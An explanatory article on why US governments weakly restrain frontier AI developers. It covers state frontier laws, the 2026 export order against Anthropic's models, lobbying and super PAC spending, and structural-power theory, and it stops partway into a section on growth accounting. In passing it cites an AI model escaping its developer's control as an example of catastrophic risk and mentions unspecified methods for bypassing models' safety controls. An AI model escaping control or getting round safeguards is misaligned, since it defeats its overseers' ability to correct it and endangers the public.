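# Political economy explanations for weak state restraint of AI developers

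## What it means for a state to restrain AI developers, and how restraint weakened after 2024

State restraint of AI developers is binding public action that can delay, stop or place conditions on the development or release of an AI model. Here "state" means government at any level, from a national parliament to the legislature of Illinois, and "developers" means frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. All four are based in the United States, so American rules for them matter far outside the country.

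In 2023 such rules seemed to be coming. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules from the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts that OpenAI was asking for a licensing system for powerful models, the European Union was reworking its AI Act to cover chatbots, and governments met in Britain for a summit on AI safety. By December 2026 the US Congress had still passed no law setting safety conditions on the development or release of a frontier model. Political economy, the study of how economic interests and political institutions shape each other, offers several explanations for this.

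### A ladder of restraint

States can restrain AI developers to different degrees. The mildest form is disclosure, where a developer must publish how it assesses and handles the dangers of its models but can then release any model it likes. Incident reporting adds a duty to tell the authorities when something goes wrong. In an outside audit, an independent examiner checks that the company does what the rules and its own published plans require. A stronger form lets officials order a developer to fix or withdraw a model, and the EU's AI Act gives the European Commission a power of this kind. Licensing is stricter still, because the developer must wait for permission, much as a drug company waits for approval. The strongest form is a halt to development or release, either of one model or across a whole industry.

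The United States has reached these rungs very unevenly.

| Rung | Federal level, December 2026 | State level, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Voluntary only | In force in California; New York from January 2027; Illinois fully from January 2028 |
| Incident reporting | Voluntary only | In force in California; New York from January 2027; Illinois by January 2028 |
| Outside audit | Voluntary only | Illinois from January 2028 |
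| Orders to correct | None under AI law | None among the main duties; fines instead |
| Licensing | None under AI law; export-licence powers exist | None |
| Halt | None under AI law; one export-control order in June 2026, lifted after 18 days | None |

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the template that the three state laws share. They cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and put the heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Those developers must publish a plan for handling catastrophic risk and file a report before deploying a new model. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident, such as a model helping with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control, could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage.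 Illinois gives companies 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger. In New York and Illinois, the penalty is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company that just meets the revenue threshold, $3 million is 0.6% of annual revenue.

Illinois went furthest, with a law that Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies it as the first in the country to require independent audits of frontier developers. But the auditor examines compliance, and a company that complies can release a model even if the state considers it unsafe.

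California legislators tried to go further in 2024 with S.B. 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. CSIS found no such duty in any of the newer bills it examined from California, New York, Illinois and Michigan. The bills that became law were the ones closest to what the companies already did. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative American Enterprise Institute, defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. A law that requires only transparency is therefore not proof of failure, though it leaves the decision to release a model with the company.

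The weaker forms of federal restraint rely on companies' promises. Six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). But the federal government has once used a form of restraint close to the strongest. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from two of its most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all customers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after what Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, described as a review of national security concerns.

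The order was not based on AI law. The government did not publish it, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as its most likely basis. That statute lets the Commerce Department inform a company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. Officials had often used this power against sales of chip-making equipment to China, but never on this scale against an AI model. Methods for bypassing the models' safety controls reportedly prompted the order. Anthropic called them minor and common to other companies' models, and it remains unclear why the government singled out Anthropic. The episode shows that the government has the legal means to stop a release within a day, so a lack of power does not explain the absence of standing rules.

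### Who can make and unmake the rules

A federal law needs a majority in both the House of Representatives and the Senate, and then the president's signature. If the president vetoes a bill, Congress can override the veto only with two-thirds of the votes in each chamber. Most bills also need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate before the Senate can vote on them. Each of these steps gives somebody the power to block a proposal, and blocking one takes far fewer allies than passing it.

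Presidents can act alone by issuing executive orders, which are instructions to federal agencies. They can do this quickly, but only within the powers that existing law provides, and the next president can revoke the orders just as quickly.

States pass their own AI laws, but Congress can override them because the Constitution ranks federal law above state law. This is called preemption. Congress could replace the California, New York and Illinois statutes with a national standard, or bar states from regulating AI without setting any federal rules. An executive order cannot preempt state laws by itself, but a president can use one to direct government lawyers to challenge them in court and to threaten to withhold federal money. Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025 but dropped it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes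 a later attempt in the House.

Federal law caps what a person may give directly to a candidate at $3,500 per election in 2025 and 2026. But a super PAC, a type of political committee, may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, mostly on advertising, as long as it does not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Through a super PAC, a company or a single rich donor can spend millions for or against one member of Congress.

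### From the Biden order to the 2026 midterms

- 30 October 2023: President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which obliged developers of the largest models to report their training runs and safety tests to the federal government.
- 20 January 2025: President Donald Trump revoked the order on the first day of his second term, and the federal reporting duty went with it.
- February 2025: France hosted the third international AI summit under the name AI Action Summit, dropping the word "safety". The United States and Britain declined to sign its closing declaration.
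- July 2025: The White House published America's AI Action Plan, which treats winning the AI race as a national security and economic imperative, as GovCIO Media & Research's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance* reported. The plan also proposed steering federal AI funding away from states with burdensome AI rules.
- September and December 2025: Newsom signed California's S.B. 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026 according to the policy group Center Forward (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December.
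- 11 December 2025: Trump signed an order creating a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlining limits on federal funding for states that keep "onerous" ones.
- June 2026: Trump signed an order inviting developers to give the government access to models before release. An adviser had earlier spoken of holding models back until "proven safe", but the final version was voluntary.
- 29 September 2026: Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, also voluntary, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."
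- 3 November 2026: Democrats won the midterm elections, which fill the whole House and about a third of the Senate halfway through a president's term. The new Congress meets in January 2027, and Trump holds the veto until January 2029.

Restraint weakened after 2024 in some ways but not others. The one standing federal duty ended in January 2025, and the main bills no longer included the stricter proposals of 2023 and 2024, licensing and the shutdown duty. But three states had enacted frontier AI laws by the end of 2026, up from none at the end of 2024.

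### Public demand without federal law

Most Americans want the government to regulate AI more. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Millman, 2026) reports an October 2026 survey of 2,980 Americans in which 76% said the government was doing too little to regulate AI, including 86% of Democrats, 68% of Republicans and 73% of people who use AI every day. On a different question in Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 66% wanted more regulation, up six points from December 2025, and 12% wanted less. Navigator is a progressive project, but 61% of the Republicans in its sample also wanted more regulation. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports that 74% of voters in a Harvard and Harris survey wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI.

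Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus among lawmakers on regulating AI in mid-September and a president still opposed to regulation. Two weeks later, the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing before the election was a weak one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). McDaniel's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) noted that lawmakers sounded more willing to regulate than before but had no quick path to a law.

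The polls leave some doubt about how strong the demand is. Someone who wants "more regulation" may be thinking of children's chatbots, jobs or power bills, and may never have considered a licence for frontier models. Support for regulation also differs from salience, which is how much voters notice and care about an issue, and Navigator's respondents put AI behind inflation and the economy. Neither party has a clear advantage on the issue. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) presents a September poll in which 64% of adults said AI was developing too quickly, but 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle it, 21% the Republicans, and 39% neither. A politician could reasonably conclude that the issue would win few votes. Even so, the gap between public demand and state restraint is wide and bipartisan enough to need explaining.

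### Why inaction is a separate reason for pessimism

People who fear a catastrophe from AI usually start with an unsolved technical problem, which is how to make sure that a system more capable than its makers will pursue the goals they intend. Some of them also worry that if states don't restrain developers, this problem will not be solved in time even if it is solvable. Suppose researchers could solve it with four more years of work, but the leading developer expects to build the dangerous system in two. That developer has little reason to wait alone, because a rival would take its place, and only governments can bind all the rivals at once. Weak restraint also matters when a safety method already works but costs money or slows a product down, because the least careful company can skip it.

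Optimists reply that governments tend to act after a scare, and the events of 2026 partly support them. In April, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model because it could find software flaws. According to CSIS, a White House committed to deregulation then began to consider reviewing models before release. The results were the voluntary order and the 18-day restriction on Anthropic. Whether a bigger scare would produce something lasting depends on what has been holding governments back.

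Three explanations are based on interests. The first is that developers and their investors can use lobbying and super PACs to block rules they dislike. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that Pritzker gave a version of this explanation when he signed the Illinois law, saying of Congress and the president that "many are captive to special interests". The second is economic dependence. Governments hesitate to restrain an industry whose spending on data centres supports growth, even if nobody lobbies them. The third is rivalry with China and the belief that slowing domestic developers would give it a decisive lead.

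According to the main rival account, restraint would be weak even without such pressure, because officials sincerely think strict rules would be premature or harmful, or do not know what to require, and because American institutions make any major law hard to pass.

Several of these explanations can be true at once, which makes them hard to tell apart. For example, a lobbyist can bring the China argument to a senator who already believes it and whose state is trying to attract a data centre.

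## The explanation from organised money: lobbying and super PACs

Most Americans want more regulation of AI. When Congress doesn't provide it, an obvious possible explanation is that the companies it would regulate have blocked it. This explanation rests not only on the size of their budgets but also on research since the 1960s by economists and political scientists, showing how a few firms can defeat a majority that disagrees with them and where in the lawmaking process their money matters most.

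### Why a few companies can outweigh a majority

The economist Mancur Olson published the basic argument in 1965 and restated it in a dictionary entry, *collective action* (2008). When a group wins a favourable law, every member benefits, including those who did nothing to get it. If the law is worth B to a group of n equal members, a member who pays for the whole campaign gets back only B/n, which is a tenth of the benefit in a group of ten and a millionth in a group of a million. Small groups can therefore organise, while very large ones usually can't unless they have "selective incentives", Olson's term for rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person contributed. Trade unions that control who gets hired have such incentives, but consumers and taxpayers mostly don't.

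Suppose a strict safety law would cost five AI developers $200 million each, or $1 billion in total, and spare the public $2 billion in expected harm. Each developer has reason to spend $20 million fighting the law even if the other four do nothing. The public's benefit comes to less than $8 per American adult, which is too little to bring many people to a hearing, so the law could fail even though its benefits are twice its costs.

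Olson also noticed that when the stakes are unequal, the group member with the most to gain tends to pay while the others free-ride. The AI industry's election money fits this pattern. Its largest super PAC, Leading the Future, reported raising $50.3 million in 2025. Four people gave $50 million of that, $12.5 million each, according to the Washington news outlet NOTUS (2026).

George Stigler, another economist, applied this kind of reasoning to regulation in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). The state can tax, forbid and compel, and an industry can raise its profits by getting the state to use these powers in its favour. Stigler listed four things industries want from the state: cash, control over the entry of new rivals, rules that hold back substitute products, and fixed prices. Railways, for example, wanted rules that held back trucks. By the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana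 limited a truck's load to 7,000 pounds if it served two or more railway stations, and so competed with trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one.

Stigler concluded that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit, though he allowed for exceptions such as heavy taxes on whiskey. This pattern is now usually called regulatory capture, but Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler's article never used the phrase. An anniversary essay on ProMarket, a website about economics and politics, treats Stigler's quoted statement as an overclaim.

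In AI, capture could take two opposite forms. Existing developers might seek a strict licence that they can afford and newcomers can't, which is closest to Stigler's examples. Or they might seek weak rules, or none. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, count both as capture if industry influence produced the outcome and it harms the public interest. In most of their 17 interviews with AI policy experts, the worry was about weak rules. Only three interviews touched on market competition. One economist thought regulatory barriers to entry hardly matter in a business where a single training run costs a billion dollars.

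### What lobbyists give to legislators who already agree

*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), by the political scientist Richard Hall and the economist Alan Deardorff, models lobbying as help for legislators who already share the client's aim, rather than as the purchase of votes. Members of Congress have too little time and staff to pursue all their goals. In this model, a lobbyist gives a sympathetic member free expert labour in the form of research, draft amendments, answers to the other side's arguments and a count of likely votes. This help doesn't change the member's opinion, but it lets him or her do more to advance the shared aim.

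This model explains why lobbyists spend much of their time with allies, which vote-buying doesn't explain well. It also implies that a senator's sincere belief that AI rules would be premature doesn't show that money had no influence. Money may be the reason that this senator had a finished amendment to offer, while a colleague who wanted stricter rules had only a speech.

Expert labour is more useful to legislators when the subject is hard. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) identifies rapid innovation, unequal information and concentrated resources as conditions that favour capture, and all three are present in AI. Legislators who know they don't understand the technology turn to people who do, many of whom work for AI companies.

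Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) argues that business influence depends on how closely voters follow an issue. Culpepper, a political scientist, compared how France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan set their rules on corporate takeovers, and found that business managers usually got their way while voters paid little attention. In such "quiet politics", legislators defer to business expertise, working groups settle the details, and few journalists follow their work. When voters pay more attention, politicians need a result that voters can recognise, and access to a committee's staff helps business less.

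If Culpepper is right, AI companies should have the most influence over obscure questions, such as how much computing power brings a model under a law, and less over chatbots for children or a data centre at the edge of town. They should also prefer elections in which nobody talks about AI. Combined with the other theories, this suggests that money should work best when it is used to block a proposal, since that takes few allies, and when most voters aren't paying attention.

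### Lobbying budgets and other channels

Companies must disclose what they spend on lobbying the federal government. For 2025, Meta reported about $26 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic about $3 million each. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI nearly doubled its spending from a year earlier, to $2.22 million, and Anthropic nearly tripled its spending, to $3.53 million, according to Financial Times figures in Digi.no's Norwegian news report *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, much as in earlier years.

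Lobbying spending continued to rise in the third quarter, when OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, nearly 60% more than a year before, according to Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). The three companies had spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any large technology company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*).

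Companies spent more as the threat of regulation grew, as the theory would predict. By October 2026, members of the current Congress had introduced at least 99 bills on AI, about half of them meant to reduce harms. But the spending totals don't show what a company lobbied for. The same budget covers government contracts, data centres, export rules and antitrust, and Anthropic has used part of its influence to argue for stricter rules. The sums are also modest for companies of this size. If $3.5 million in half a year buys much influence, it probably does so as Hall and Deardorff described, by paying for specialists whom legislators find useful.

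Wei and colleagues looked for influence that does not appear on disclosure forms. In January and February 2024 they interviewed congressional staff, academics, think-tank experts and grantmakers, and contacted nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. Interviewees most often named agenda-setting (15 of 17 interviews), or influence over which questions lawmakers ask. Companies can set the agenda by warning of an arms race with China, by publishing voluntary safety policies that later become templates for laws, or by moving a debate into technical details where they know more than anyone else. *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, a University of Edinburgh summary of later research, lists "regulation stifles innovation" and "red tape" as the dominant narratives.

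Direct advocacy came next, mentioned in 13 interviews. It includes private meetings and dinners, which one expert said politicians feel they have to accept because refusing looks like a snub. In ten interviews, experts mentioned academic research, which often depends on companies for money and computing power. In nine, they mentioned information management, in which a company withholds what it knows about its models or publicises only the flattering examples. Donations came up as an important channel in only four interviews, though one further expert expected them to become important later.

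These are perceptions from a small sample, and they can't establish that any channel changed a law. Most interviewees did not believe American AI policy was already captured, though many worried about how much influence companies had.

The experts disagreed about the "revolving door", the movement of staff between government and industry. Some saw no major problem yet. One predicted that it could reach the scale seen in the defence industry once there were rules to interpret, because the officials who wrote them would be so valuable to industry. Another recalled that the top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had left for Microsoft, which was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum.

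People have since moved in both directions between the AI industry and government. Sriram Krishnan went from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz to the White House as an adviser on AI policy. Michael Kratsios, a former executive at the data company Scale AI, became President Trump's science adviser. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the government's AI Safety Institute, and Tarun Chhabra, a national security official under President Biden, both joined Anthropic. This revolving door gives several companies access to government, but they want different policies. Andreessen Horowitz opposes strict rules, while Anthropic wants some.

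### California's S.B. 1047

In 2024 a strict bill for frontier developers needed only the governor's signature to become law. State Senator Scott Wiener had introduced the bill, S.B. 1047, that February. In its final form it covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety plan and build in a way to shut the model down completely. Developers would also have needed yearly outside audits from 2026 and would have had to report any safety incident within 72 hours.

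The bill would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as a weapon that causes mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure that does at least $500 million in damage. For the worst violations, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30% for repeat violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, those penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million, ten times the maximums that New York and Illinois later set.

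OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator. OpenAI argued that the federal government should make such rules and that the bill could drive talent and companies out of California. Other opponents feared the bill would harm open models, which anyone can download and alter, because a developer can't shut down copies it no longer controls. Eight California Democrats in the US House urged Governor Newsom to veto it, and Nancy Pelosi, the former House Speaker, also opposed it. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, as did Elon Musk, who owned a frontier developer.

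Anthropic wanted the bill changed so that the state would punish companies mainly for harm that had happened, rather than enforce detailed precautions in advance. In August legislators accepted much of this. They dropped a proposed state agency for frontier models and the criminal penalties for lying to it, narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred, and replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take "reasonable care". Anthropic then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, while OpenAI stayed opposed.

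Both chambers passed the amended bill by about three votes to one. Industry pressure had softened the text but had not stopped it in the 120-member legislature. The bill's industry opponents then needed to win over only one person, Governor Newsom, who vetoed it on 29 September 2024. His veto message criticised the bill for covering models based on their size and cost. He argued that a small specialised model might be just as dangerous, so the law could create a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards even to basic functions. He rejected waiting for a catastrophe before acting, and asked a group of experts to help design something better.

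These reasons have some force, but S.B. 53, which Newsom signed a year later, counts against one of them because it also identifies models by computing power, with the same threshold. It left out the shutdown duty, the yearly audits and the limit on release, so these probably mattered more to him than how the law identified models. His acceptance of the threshold also has an innocent explanation, since a law that only requires disclosure does less damage if it covers the wrong models, and his experts had recommended transparency. The veto is consistent with Newsom giving in to an important home industry or being convinced by its arguments. Either way, the companies got the outcome most of them had asked for.

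### The method copied from crypto

When the AI industry began to spend heavily on elections, it borrowed a method from Fairshake, a super PAC that cryptocurrency companies and investors had set up. Fairshake and its affiliates put about $200 million into the 2024 elections, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). They built a fund that every candidate would hear about, then used a large part of it to punish a few opponents. They spent about $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary and about $40 million on the Ohio race in which Sherrod Brown, the chairman of the Senate banking committee, was seeking re-election. Both candidates lost. The group also supported friendly candidates in both parties. In 2025 Congress passed a law that the crypto industry had wanted on stablecoins, which are crypto tokens tied to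 the value of a currency.

Punishing one member of Congress with an election defeat is efficient because it also deters others, who can read about the defeat and wonder whether a bill is worth the risk. When the threat succeeds, the super PAC doesn't have to spend anything. Election filings may therefore understate its influence, because they don't record the bills that legislators quietly drop.

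Support for likely winners has a different purpose. It buys goodwill and access, and it makes the fund look powerful. By early July 2026, 25 of the 28 candidates whom Leading the Future supported had won their party primaries. A group that picks favourites will have a record like that whether or not its advertisements change any votes. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most Republicans with AI super PAC support lost in November.

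Primaries are also cheap. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that one of Leading the Future's affiliates had spent about $747,000 on the Texas Republican Chris Gober by late February, nearly half of all advertising on Gober's behalf. That would be a very small share of the spending in a contested Senate race.

The advertisements seldom mention the industry that pays for them. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analysed more than 300 online video campaigns and found contradictory messages. One campaign promoted a Utah Democrat, Ben McAdams, for having "fought back against MAGA", Trump's political movement. Another presented Gober as a "MAGA warrior". Both used money from Leading the Future, and neither mentioned AI.

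Culpepper's theory explains why a donor from the AI industry would pay for advertisements about Trump instead of AI. Advertisements about AI would remind voters of a subject on which most of them disagree with the donor. Advertising about Trump can help to elect the same candidate without drawing attention to AI, and the candidate still knows who paid. But secrecy is hard to keep when the fund has to be large and visible to frighten anyone. Alex Bores, a New York legislator whom Leading the Future opposed in a House primary, said that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

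### Leading the Future, Meta and later entrants

Leading the Future started in August 2025, about a month after the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip the proposed ban on state AI laws from a larger bill. The Next Web's *AI companies are spending hundreds of millions on the midterms* (2026) describes the election money as the industry's response to that loss. The main donors are the firm Andreessen Horowitz, its founders Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna. The investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway and the AI search company Perplexity gave smaller sums.

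Two political consultants, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, lead the network, and Vlasto had worked for Fairshake. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* traces several other people and tactics to the crypto campaign through Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm. Leading the Future mostly passes its money on to other groups. Think Big aims advertisements at Democratic voters and American Mission at Republican ones, and each had received about $20 million by November 2026. A nonprofit arm, Build American AI, buys advertisements about policy rather than candidates, as Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported at its launch.

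Nonprofits, unlike super PACs, do not have to name their donors. They can even run advertisements that criticise a candidate's record on AI and report only their total income once a year, as long as the advertisements avoid phrases such as "vote for". In May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center, a group that favours stricter campaign finance rules, complained to the Federal Election Commission that the super PACs Think Big and American Mission had concealed how they spent their money by paying through shell companies (*AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges*).

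Leading the Future wants a single national framework for AI. NOTUS calls this phrase an industry euphemism for blocking state laws, but Vlasto denies that the group opposes such laws and points to its support for New York's RAISE Act. Governor Hochul had pressed legislators to weaken that act's reporting duties and reduce its penalties, and Leading the Future backed the resulting version. It still spent about $8 million against Bores, largely because he had helped to lead an earlier, stricter version. The group therefore seems to want weak rules that apply everywhere, rather than no rules at all.

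Meta set up its own political committees and focused on state races. It announced a committee for California in August 2025 and another for other states, the American Technology Excellence Project, in September. By early 2026 it planned to spend about $65 million through these and two smaller committees, one for each party. The organised-money explanation fits state races well because few voters follow them and a modest sum can have a large effect.

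Innovation Council Action, backed by the investor and White House adviser David Sacks, arrived later with a pledge of about $100 million. It plans to score members of Congress on how far they support Trump's AI agenda and use the scores to decide whom to help, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). This makes industry pressure harder to separate from presidential pressure, because a Republican who loses points offends both the industry and the president.

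News reports often mix up the amounts these groups have announced, received and spent, which differ widely for the two largest networks.

| | Leading the Future and affiliates | Public First Action and affiliates |
|---|---|---|
| Raised, by the group's own account | $125 million by the end of 2025; over $140 million by April 2026 | Over $80 million by June 2026 |
| Received, according to federal filings | $50.3 million by the main super PAC in 2025; $125 million from the Brockmans, Andreessen Horowitz and its founders by November 2026 | $24.3 million from the nonprofit to three super PACs |
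| Spent on candidates | Over $24 million by the end of June 2026; $7.4 million on general-election races by 26 October | $20 million by the end of June 2026 |

At the end of 2025, Leading the Future claimed two and a half times as much money as its main super PAC had reported. The difference may have been partly money in the nonprofit arm and partly unpaid pledges. This hardly matters for deterring candidates, because a pledge can frighten them before it is paid. Late in October 2026, the network still had $34 million on hand.

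Totals for the whole industry's political money vary with what they include. Tech Oversight Project's *Tracking Big Tech's AI Super PACs* (2026) found that 17 committees had raised over $237 million and spent $54 million by mid-June. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) put the gifts of AI developers and a few leading individuals at over $180 million by September. According to the latter report, the industry first gave to Trump's inauguration, gained influence over policy, and then turned to Congress to elect enough friendly members before the main votes on AI. In this account, election spending and lobbying are two stages of one effort, since the allies who win can later use the free labour that lobbyists offer.

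### An industry on both sides

Some of the political money supports AI regulation. Public First Action, a nonprofit led by former Democratic congressman Brad Carson and others, campaigns for stronger AI safeguards and gives money to one super PAC for Democrats, one for Republicans and one for both. Anthropic has given the nonprofit $40 million, and Carson says that employees of OpenAI and Google have also donated. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, was therefore wrong when he told the Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability".

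The division weakens any theory that treats "the AI industry" as a group with a single interest. Olson's reasoning applies to groups whose members want the same thing, and frontier developers do so only on some questions. According to CNBC, both networks accept some guardrails and want to protect children online. They disagree most about preemption, which Public First opposes unless Congress first adopts strong rules.

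Anthropic presents its gifts as a matter of safety. In its February announcement (2026), it argued that effective rules would bring "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less", and that transparency duties should fall only on developers of the most powerful models. By July it thought transparency was no longer enough. Its second announcement (2026) called for independent evaluation, civil penalties and, ultimately, a way for governments to slow or block the release of a model that poses a serious risk of catastrophe, which would go further than any American frontier law.

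Critics say Anthropic supports regulation to protect its position as an incumbent. In October 2025 Sacks accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a wave of state laws that he said hurt start-ups. The charge follows Stigler's theory closely. Anthropic already pays for safety research and testing, so a rule requiring everyone to do the same would add less to its costs than to its rivals'. One former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may support regulation because it turns their existing practice into law and forces competitors to match it.

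There is evidence for both readings, and both could be true, since a company can sincerely believe in regulation and still prefer the kinds that suit it. The revenue threshold in the main state laws spares start-ups most of the burden, so these laws are a poor way to keep newcomers out. A power to block releases would also threaten Anthropic as much as anyone. But the company has asked for tighter export controls on chips and action against distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one), which would hold back its competitors, especially Chinese ones, while burdening Anthropic little. In 2024 it asked California for weaker enforcement before it gave S.B. 1047 its lukewarm approval.

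Anthropic says that Public First Action may use both of the company's donations only for public education and policy work, not to influence the election of any candidate. This condition may have little practical effect, because a gift that pays for policy work frees other donors' money for elections. By the end of June the group had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million from Anthropic, and the other $60 million was more than enough to cover everything its super PACs received. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave $1 million of his own money to one of the super PACs, without such a restriction (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*).

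Anthropic said its second donation was meant to "raise the salience" of the policy debate, and in Culpepper's theory higher salience favours regulation. Public First's super PACs have been less consistent in raising it. Like their opponents, they have run advertisements that did not mention AI and instead praised one candidate as an ally of Trump and another as a critic of him.

A divided industry can still prevent a law, because blocking one takes fewer allies than passing one. This means $40 million spent in favour of a law does not fully offset $40 million spent against it.

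## The explanation from economic dependence: data-centre investment and growth

Governments need economic growth, which depends partly on how much private companies invest. An official who fears that a rule would cut investment may drop the rule before any company complains. Political scientists call this influence, which requires no lobbying or advertising, the structural power of business. In AI, it would come from the hundreds of billions of dollars that technology companies spend each year on data centres, which hold the computers that train and run AI models.

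### Power without lobbying

Charles Lindblom, an American political scientist, gave the theory its best-known form in his 1977 book *Politics and Markets*. A government can forbid a company to do many things but can't order it to build a factory, so it has to offer inducements. This gives business what Lindblom called a privileged position. A review in The New York Review of Books contrasted the argument with liberal political scientists' habit of treating companies as one interest group among many, like trade unions and churches. A later essay, *Politics is no Match for Business*, applies Lindblom's argument to Elon Musk's dealings with the social democratic government of Brandenburg, the German state where Tesla opened a factory.

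The sociologist Fred Block worked out the mechanism in the 1970s, in an essay that the socialist magazine Jacobin later reprinted as *The Ruling Class Does Not Rule*. Whatever their beliefs, politicians and officials need a healthy economy, because taxes fund the state and voters turn against the government during a slump. Investors watch for higher taxes, interfering agencies and other signs of trouble, and Block calls the sum of their judgements "business confidence". When it falls, each company decides on its own to cut investment, unemployment rises and the government loses support. Officials who foresee this avoid policies that would set it off. Lobbying and campaign donations also help business, but Block considers them only "the icing on the cake".

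This veto can fail. In a major war, military orders keep factories busy and the government controls the movement of capital. In a depression, investment is already so low that the threat of losing more does little to deter the government. Block argues that the great expansions of state power came in such periods, or during reconstruction after a war.

Companies sometimes make the threat openly. Jacobin's *When Capitalists Go on Strike* (2017) cites the head of a technology company who refused to bring home $181 billion held abroad until the government offered "a fair rate" of tax.

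*Structural Dependence of the State on Capital* (Przeworski and Wallerstein, 1988) tested the theory with a formal model and found it false in a static sense. With suitable taxes, a government could divide income between workers and owners in almost any way and private investment would continue. For example, it could tax the profits that owners spend and spare those they reinvest. A company that expects a burden next year may still cut investment now. But the result shows that a policy can cost businesses money without reducing investment. A safety rule could therefore annoy AI developers, and even cost them a good deal, without reducing data-centre construction.

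The explanations from economic dependence and organised money make different predictions. If organised money weakens restraint, politicians who take none of it should be freer to regulate, and companies should have the most influence on obscure issues that voters ignore. Fear of harming the economy should constrain even politicians who have no contact with lobbyists, including on prominent issues, because voters notice recessions.

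The explanations also differ on which rules governments are likely to avoid. Donors may fight any rule they dislike, including a fine or a disclosure duty that has no effect on construction. A government worried about growth would resist measures that threaten investment but accept those that don't. Its reluctance would also rise and fall with AI's importance to the economy, regardless of lobbying budgets.

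### How investment enters the growth figures

Gross domestic product, or GDP, is the value of what a country produces in a given period. Statisticians can add it up from spending:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

The amount that one kind of spending adds to growth depends on its size and on how fast it is growing after inflation:

contribution to growth ≈ share of GDP × real growth rate

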